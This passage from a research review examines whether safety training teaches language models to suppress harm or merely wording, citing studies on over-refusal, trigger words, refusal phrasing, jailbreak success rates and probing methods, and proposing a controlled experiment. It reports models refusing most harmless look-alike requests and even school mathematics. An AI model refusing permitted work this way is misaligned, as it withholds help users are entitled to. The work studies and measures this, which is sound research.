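| Same details, new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Training on harmful examples alone made the model refuse nearly everything, so the last column is more informative. Changing the words hardly affected the refusal rate, although Xue and colleagues call the triggers linguistic cues. The rate fell substantially only when the request no longer mentioned things such as the filing cabinet. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests about certain objects and situations regardless of wording, which is broader than suppressing phrases but still not a response to harm.

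Activations in a Llama 2 model are consistent with this reading. Ordinary requests that the model refused had activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than ordinary requests it answered did. Since activations reflect subject matter as well as phrasing, this doesn't show which of the two caused the refusals.

### How a harmless cue comes to cause refusals

A toy model with two features shows how this can happen. Let $x_{\text{harm}}$ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $x_{\text{cue}}$ be 1 if the request mentions a filing cabinet. The model refuses with probability

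$$P = \sigma\big(b + w_{\text{harm}}\,x_{\text{harm}} + w_{\text{cue}}\,x_{\text{cue}}\big)$$

All three weights start at zero, so $P$ is 0.5 for every request. With $r = 1$ when the training example calls for a refusal and $r = 0$ when it calls for an answer, a training step of size $\eta$ makes these changes:

$$\Delta b = \eta\,(r - P), \qquad \Delta w_{\text{harm}} = \eta\,(r - P)\,x_{\text{harm}}, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{cue}} = \eta\,(r - P)\,x_{\text{cue}}$$

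A request to burgle a filing cabinet has both features, so a refusal example raises both feature weights and the constant $b$ by $0.5\eta$ each. The harm and the cabinet get equal credit because nothing in the example distinguishes them. The increase in $b$ makes the model more likely to refuse any request.

The same step can also include a harmless example. A question about cooking pasta has neither feature, so it lowers only $b$, back to zero. The cue keeps its weight of $0.5\eta$, so the model now leans toward refusing a harmless question about a filing cabinet. If the harmless example is instead about a filing cabinet, it lowers both $b$ and $w_{\text{cue}}$ to zero, and only $w_{\text{harm}}$ stays positive. Real requests contain many cues, so several small weights can add up to a refusal.

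Xue and colleagues tested a similar remedy. Safety training usually mixes in general harmless instructions, and they replaced about 22,000 of these with 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful ones. They tried this with both refusal imitation and reinforcement learning on the same Llama 3 model. In the table below, the first four columns of figures give refusal rates on harmless requests, and the last gives the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

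| Training | Harmless data | General requests | School mathematics | Database queries | Look-alikes | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Imitation | General | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Imitation | Matched | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 6.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

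Matched examples reduced over-refusal under both methods but also made the models somewhat less safe. How closely the examples matched also mattered. With imitation, refusals of general requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% when the researchers used the looser rewrites, which dropped one detail. A model can evidently learn to distinguish harm from the features that usually accompany it, but it may need training data in which one appears without the other.

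The cue explanation does not fit the model trained by imitation with general data well. That model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which have almost nothing in common with burglary, so it had mostly just learned to refuse. The explanation fits the model trained by reinforcement learning with general data much better, because that model answered mathematics and database questions normally but refused nearly every harmless request that resembled a harmful one.

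### How much can one word do?

Released chat models react to individual words as well. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight of them, with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added a harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had answered. The refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The irrelevant word caused the extra refusals, though they weren't mistakes, since the prompts were already harmful.

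The researchers also took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. Similar substitutions in harmful requests lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, although about a quarter of those requests contained a word, such as "bomb", with no neutral equivalent. These models' refusals of harmful requests therefore depend partly on vocabulary.

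For each of 24 word pairs, the researchers added either a harm word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", to 96 prompts and took the difference between the resulting activations. Just before the model began its answer, 21 of the 24 harm words had moved the activations in nearly the same direction (cosines of 0.82 to 0.96 with the average). Subtracting that direction undid between 41% and 92% of the rise in refusals, while subtracting random directions of the same size had little effect.

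Neither explanation alone easily accounts for this result. An irrelevant word caused the refusal, which suggests a surface-level effect, but different words acted through the same direction, which suggests a shared representation. In the model they studied most closely, the researchers could predict a word's effect fairly well from its embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent it. The models seem to respond to words' harmful associations, which are a kind of meaning, but different from the meaning of the request.

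The models may have refused because the added word seemed to change the request's meaning. In a related test on harmless prompts, almost 99% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. A question that ends with a stray "bomb" is ambiguous, and a cautious reader might also hesitate. The synonym test avoids this problem because it keeps the request's meaning the same, and its effects were smaller. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita caution that their experiments don't show that safety training created the sensitivity to wording, since they didn't examine the models before that training.

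### Apologies and explanations

How much a model relies on such cues depends partly on the form of the refusals it imitates. A typical refusal opens with a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and continues with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on different combinations of these two parts. They started with base models that had no previous instruction tuning, trained them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the refusals.

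The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A good model has low rates in the first two columns and high rates in the last two.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
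| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| 15 varied statements and rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Dropping the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal and made little difference to safety, including on four jailbreak benchmarks. The most informative result is in the second row, where a fixed opener thanking the user did almost as much damage as the apology, even though thanking has nothing to do with refusing. The problem seems to be using one predictable opener for all the safety examples. A model can learn when to produce a fixed opener from a few rough cues in the request, but to explain why counterfeiting is illegal, it has to use what the request is about.

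Kim and Kim also tested whether a refusal statement could become associated with a particular word. For each of five words, they added the stock statement only to the 50 or so training refusals whose request contained that word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" questions, such as one about photography, fell from 88% to 72%. With any of the other four words, compliance with those questions stayed at 88% or 90%. When the word was "steal", compliance with harmless "steal" questions fell similarly, from 64% to 52%.

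The evidence for the other words is weaker. There were only 50 test questions per word, so the drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, is three questions. Compliance on "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was paired with "money", but it also fell to 42% when the statement was paired with a different word, so most of the drop was not specific to "money". Still, the "shoot" result shows that training can tie refusals to a single word, much as the surface-level explanation describes.

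### Do these failures count against penalties?

Much of the evidence on wording is of little use for judging penalties on harmful answers. Kim and Kim used only imitation training. The eight models in the single-word study were finished products, and most of the models in the rewording study had been through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their failures show that the combined training wasn't enough, but not which part failed.

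Xue and colleagues' comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning is more useful here because it used one model and the same kinds of data. Reinforcement learning, which includes a penalty, avoided the blanket refusals that imitation produced. With general harmless data, however, it still refused 98.5% of look-alikes, compared with 99.9% for imitation. Over-refusal of look-alikes is therefore a problem for training with penalties too. The theft-to-bomb experiment supports this, since Safe Unlearning over-refused far more than plain imitation did on Llama.

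The toy model suggests why. It can only refuse or answer, so making an answer less likely makes a refusal more likely, and penalizing answers ties refusal to the same harmless cues as rewarding refusals does. Real penalties are more specific because they apply to the text of a particular answer. Someone who has the key to a lock needs different instructions from someone forcing it, so penalizing instructions for forcing the lock should have little effect on most of the harmless answer, except for common parts such as the opener.

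By that reasoning, a penalty used without example refusals should cause less over-refusal than one combined with them. Circuit Breaker's low over-refusal rate on Llama is consistent with this, but the method acts on activations, so it is only indirect evidence about penalties on answers. The cross-language toxicity result is the best evidence here that a penalty can follow meaning when the wording changes, though it concerns offensive text rather than dangerous instructions.

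### Safety gains without harmful examples

In two studies from 2026, models became safer after training on data that contained few or no harmful requests. Suppression of harmful words can't explain these gains, because the data contained almost no harmful words for the models to learn to suppress.

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 short statements about personality. The models learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits like malice or sycophancy. During training, an algorithm searched for changes to the models' activations that would cause wrong responses, and the models learned to respond correctly despite those changes.

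On Llama 3, success rates fell from 17% to 5% for plain harmful requests, from 27% to 0% for the GCG attack and from 25% to 3% for PAIR. The gains were small on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. The researchers also trained a reversed version to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. An automated attack called TAP succeeded 38% of the time against this version, compared with 26% before training and 6% after the normal training. The content of the statements therefore seems to matter, although GCG succeeded 20% of the time against the reversed version, slightly less often than against the original model.

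Both models had already been through safety training, so the personality statements may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. In support of this, the trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, which makes it hard to believe that the model understood harm better. It still answered ordinary requests, so it had not started refusing everything.

The second study avoids that problem. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions, most of them unrelated to safety. One was whether you can avoid failing an exam by not taking it. Each model wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy of it, which also saw a description of the trick, supplied the training signal. The idea was that a model trained to look past misleading wording might also notice the harmful purpose of an innocent-sounding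 request.

The table gives the share of unsafe or controversial answers on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak benchmark. The safety training consisted of imitation on 5,000 examples, none of them jailbreaks.

| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
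| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

Trick questions alone did more on this benchmark than safety training alone. Across three benchmarks they reduced unsafe answers in eight of nine comparisons, by 9.2 percentage points on average. They also slightly lowered refusals of harmless look-alikes on all three models, for instance from 4% to 2% on Qwen3-8B. A model that had only become more sensitive to alarming words, or more inclined to refuse, would have moved the other way. (When safety training followed, over-refusal was up to 2 points higher with the trick questions than without them.)

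The researchers classed 681 of the training questions, or 0.95%, as safety-related, and they didn't repeat the training without them. They also ran each training setup only once. Because they had no comparison group trained the same way on ordinary questions, part of the gain could come from the training method itself.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on disguised harmful requests to find out what had changed. Among models with safety training, those that had first seen trick questions were no better at working out a request's real purpose, but they were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to let a safety rule determine the response before any harmful planning began. If the written reasoning reflects how the models reached their answers, the trick questions made them more likely to act on a judgment they could already make, rather than giving them a better concept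 of harm.

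## What experiment would separate the two explanations?

A decisive experiment would train models by different methods from the same starting point, then test them on answers in which harm and wording vary independently. It would also interfere with each model's internal representation of harm to see whether the transfer depends on it. Earlier studies have done most of these steps separately, but apparently nobody has combined them. Combining them matters because probes, ablations and transfer tests can each mislead in a different way.

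### Probes

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a corpus a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can only learn such labels by memorizing which word is which. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

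On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticizes this control task as unnatural. In its example, the task gives "love" the same label every time, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. Harm also depends on context, since "kill" is harmful in one request and harmless in another. A better control for a harm probe is a harmless request with the same structure as a harmful one.

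Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran that control in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Paraphrasing the harmless requests to remove the old structure raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%.

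Other probes raise fewer false alarms. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a probe flagged only 12% of harmless look-alikes. But it gave harmful requests from the same benchmark an average score of 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for requests worded like its training data. Adding more varied harmful examples to its training data raised its false-alarm rate to 64%.

A probe that passes every check may still detect information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't need.

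### Ablations and other interventions

Changing a representation comes closer to showing that the model uses it, but the change can disrupt more than its target. During prefilling attacks, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, and refusals returned to 100%. The average activation for harmless requests had the same effect, so almost any large disruption at that point may have been enough. Harm did have a much smaller effect of its own, since adding only the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

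Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights they pruned were necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model that keeps only those weights stops working.

An intervention can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when a direction mixes two unrelated properties. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the model refuse if it were active, but it is 0 for both kinds of request. A harmful request then has the activation $(1, 0)$, a harmless one has $(0, 0)$, and the model treats them alike.

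If we copy the harmful request's position along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ into the harmless request's activation, the activation becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the model moves toward refusing. The diagonal seems to represent harm and control refusal, although the model never uses it that way.

Copying the whole activation exposes the mistake, because it gives $(1, 0)$ and no refusal. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for any direction found by training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the other diagonal contributes −0.5, which cancels the 0.5. Methods that reward a larger effect tend to select parts whose effects cancel in this way. On one benchmark, the median score of a common method was two to three times that of copying the whole activation.

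Researchers could also make the opposite error and miss a component's role when they disable it. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that backup components can take over in such cases.

### Transfer tests

A transfer test doesn't alter the model's activations, but new harmful requests often share wording with old ones. Kwon tried to separate harmfulness from wording by sorting requests by whether they were harmful and whether they contained words from a list of alarming terms. A small Qwen model refused all the harmful requests, with or without those words. It refused 59% of the harmless requests that contained them and 8% of the harmless requests that didn't.

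Kwon concludes that refusal mainly tracks harm. That is plausible, but both harmful groups came from AdvBench, so they still shared its blunt phrasing once the alarming words were gone. The two harmless groups came from different datasets. Alarming words also cannot raise a refusal rate that is already 100%. On SmolLM2, which refuses less often, they raised refusals of harmful requests from 59% to 66%.

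This sorting used finished models, so it can't show what a particular kind of training changed. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the training as well as the test.

### Five models from one checkpoint

The experiment would start from a checkpoint that follows instructions but has had little or no safety training, because otherwise every method could build on existing refusals. All five models would use the same requests, perhaps several hundred about theft. Each would come with a refusal, a harmful answer, and a harmless counterpart with its own request, matched for length, format and, as far as possible, vocabulary.

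| Model | Training raises | Training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal imitation | The refusals | Nothing directly |
| Penalty only | Nothing directly | The harmful answers |
| Imitation and penalty | The refusals | The harmful answers |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own safe answers | The model's own harmful answers |
| Harmless penalty | Nothing directly | The matched harmless answers |

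All five would also train on the same ordinary dialogues to preserve general ability. Reinforcement learning can use the same requests but not the same answers, because the model writes its own.

The harmless penalty is the most important addition because it measures how much any penalty of this size damages the model and also directly tests the surface-level explanation. If suppression depends only on wording, penalizing instructions for opening your own lock should suppress similarly worded burglary instructions about as much as penalizing other burglary instructions does.

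The OLMo comparison also lacked a control for the effect of additional training itself. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) shows how to build one with ordinary fine-tuning. Further training on code or biomedical text improved a Llama model in those subjects but barely changed the internal measure under study, so additional training alone didn't explain the larger changes in models trained to follow instructions.

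Comparing the methods is only fair at equal strength. The four safety-trained models should give harmful answers equally often to unseen theft requests in familiar wording. A target of around 20% would be better than zero, since the *DANGERLENS* experiments found internal differences between models whose attack success was uniformly near zero. The models should also have moved equally far from the checkpoint, measured for example by

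$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $x$ ranges over a fixed set of prompts, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The harmless-penalty model can't match the others on harmfulness. It would have to match them on distance and on how far its penalized answers fell.

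Researchers can't meet both conditions by adjusting training time alone, so they would have to train models with each method at several settings and choose the closest matches. Zhou did something similar with two sets of models trained to give identical answers, one from ordinary instructions and the other from made-up codes. The weight changes were similar in size, ranging from 9.19 to 9.71 on Qwen3-4B. But changes in later layers depended much more on changes in earlier layers in the models that learned the codes, so models with the same outputs and weight changes of similar size can evidently work differently inside.

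The tests should also cover several stages of training, since Wang and colleagues found that the role of DPO's penalty changed late in training.

### Crossing harm with wording

The test answers should concern a subject that never came up in training, such as passports. If the training answers were numbered steps with stock openers, the four test sets could look like this:

| | Training phrases and format | Different phrases and format |
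|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Numbered steps for forging a passport | Advice on forging one, written as a conversation |
| **Harmless** | Numbered steps for renewing a passport | Advice on renewing one, written as a conversation |

The requests would need the same treatment, or the model could respond to familiar wording there. For each answer, the measure is the fall in log-probability since the start of training:

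$$F = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the model trained with the penalty alone gave these average falls. **The numbers are invented.**

| | Shared wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared harm** | 6 | 4 |
| **No shared harm** | 3 | 1 |

The effect of harm is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of wording is the average difference between the columns:

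$$\text{harm effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-3)+(4-1)\big] = 3$$

$$\text{wording effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-4)+(3-1)\big] = 2$$

The fall of 1 in the last cell is damage that occurs when neither factor is present. Both explanations would be partly right here, with harm contributing more. The falls are in natural logarithms, so a fall of 6 makes an answer about 400 times less likely, and a fall of 4 makes it about 55 times less likely.

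The averages can hide an interaction between harm and familiar wording. If the first cell were 9 instead of 6, the harm effect would be 6 with familiar wording but 3 without it. That would suggest that the model has a concept of harm, and that familiar wording either activates it more strongly or strengthens the penalty on it.

The harmless-penalty model shows whether the harm effect comes from penalizing harm. Suppose its falls were 3 and 1 in both rows. Its harm effect would be zero, so the other model's effect of 3 would depend on what the training penalized. If its falls were instead 6, 4, 3 and 1, the same as the other model's, harmful answers would be easier to suppress whatever the penalty. Without the harmless-penalty model, researchers would mistake that for concept-level suppression.

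The four sets should also start out about equally probable, because the squeezing effect lowers the probability of unlikely answers more. Raters should also judge answers that the models write themselves, because a model can assign a very low log-probability to one forgery guide and still write another.

Each cell needs many subjects and many phrasings, because with only a few examples, differences due to particular prompts and words could easily be mistaken for an effect of harm. In the word-pair experiment by Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, about 30% of the squared size of the changes in activations was common to every combination of prompt and word, 32% depended on the prompt, 15% depended on the word, and the rest was specific to particular combinations. The researchers conclude that safety evaluations should control for vocabulary.

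### Does the transfer depend on the harm representation?

A harm effect would show that something correlated with harm matters, but it wouldn't identify the representation involved. For that, researchers can use a mediation test, a form of the causal mediation analysis described earlier. Let $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ be the activations of the starting model and the trained model on the same text, and let $P$ keep only the part of an activation that lies along the harm directions. The test replaces $h_\theta$ with

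$$h' = h_\theta + P\,(h_0 - h_\theta)$$

and lets the trained model continue from there. This restores the harm representation to its value before training and leaves everything else alone.

In the invented example, suppose the restoration changes the four falls from 6, 4, 3 and 1 to 3.5, 1.5, 3 and 1. The harm effect drops from 3 to 0.5, while the wording effect stays at 2. That would mean five sixths of the harm effect depended on the change in that representation.

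This is a form of activation patching between models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that patching the outputs of one group of attention heads was enough to make Llama-7B match its fine-tuned versions at tracking objects in a text.

The nearest equivalent in safety research is a toxicity experiment by Yang and colleagues, who set neurons in the original model to the values they had after DPO. This shows which changes are enough to reduce toxicity, whereas restoring the old values in the trained model would show which changes are necessary. Because they used the same average value for each neuron on every prompt, their test couldn't show whether the change depends on harm in the input.

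A serious limitation of the restoration test is that it can miss concept-level suppression. Training might leave the harm representation unchanged but alter how later layers respond to it. That would still be concept-level suppression, but the test would come out negative because there would be nothing to restore.

This possibility is realistic. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), probes classified negated statements as true or false with maximum or near-maximum accuracy in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Later training mostly fixed the answers by changing how the models used the information. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about whether news texts were human or AI-written to a model's training data. The model improved on newspaper and textbook texts but gave reversed judgments on chat messages, in line with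 a probe fitted to news. It had apparently learned to rely on a feature that pointed the wrong way in chats. A penalty could similarly attach to a feature that tracks harm only in the training answers.

To cover the blind spot, researchers would also replace the harm part of the activation for a forgery answer with the harm part for the matched renewal answer, in both the starting model and the trained one. They would then measure how much the forgery answer's log-probability falls from the altered starting model to the altered trained model. Because both models are altered, damage from the replacement itself should largely cancel. If the suppression depends on the model's representation of harm, the forgery answer's log-probability should now fall about as little as the renewal answer's.

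Both interventions need the controls described above, including random directions of the same size, a direction that tracks wording, and a comparison with replacing the whole activation. The harm directions should come from the starting model and from requests outside the test, and they should not be trained to maximize their effect. Even then, activations that mix two models are not natural states of either, a limit that Zhou acknowledges for a similar method.

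### How to read the results

The table assumes that the harmless-penalty model shows no harm effect of its own. "Intervention" means whichever of the two has the larger effect.

| Harm effect | Wording effect | Result of the intervention | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | Most of the harm effect disappears | Concept-level suppression |
| Near zero | Large | Little changes | Surface-level suppression |
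| Large | Large | The harm effect disappears and the wording effect remains | A mixture |
| Large only with familiar wording | Large | The harm effect disappears | A concept of harm that depends on familiar wording |
| Large | Any size | Little changes | Another shared feature, such as a general signal to refuse, or a poor choice of harm directions |
| Near zero | Near zero | Little changes | Neither; any equal fall in all four sets is general damage |

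Comparing the methods also tests whether the penalty itself contributes to the transfer. If refusal imitation and the penalty have equally large harm effects at matched strength, the transfer probably comes from representations the checkpoint already had, not from anything specific to the penalty. If only the models trained with a penalty show a harm effect, penalizing harmful answers would matter in its own right.

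### What stands in the way

The hardest problem is defining harm independently of vocabulary. Replacing "forging" with "renewing" removes the harm but also changes the wording. The word-counting classifier from Wang and colleagues would be a good check. If it can distinguish the harmful test answers from the harmless ones, harm and wording are still correlated. Human raters don't fully solve the problem, since alarming words may influence their judgments too.

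Invented words might help separate the two explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of the checkpoint that one made-up word refers to something dangerous and another word refers to a kitchen tool, then swap the meanings in a second copy. The same text would be harmful for one model and harmless for the other, so vocabulary couldn't explain a difference between them. Zhou's models learned their made-up codes almost perfectly, which suggests that teaching the words is feasible. But a model could learn what a new word means without connecting it to its existing representation of harm, so researchers would have to confirm the connection with a probe before starting safety training.

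Jain and colleagues used a synthetic grammar that already provides part of this design, but their model was too small to settle the question. Larger models may represent harm along several shifting directions, so a negative mediation result could just mean that the researchers changed the wrong ones.

The experiment would also take a lot of compute. In Zhou's study, three runs of the same comparison on Qwen3-4B gave effects of 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1. With that much variation, each of the five methods would need several runs at every setting, on models of more than one size.
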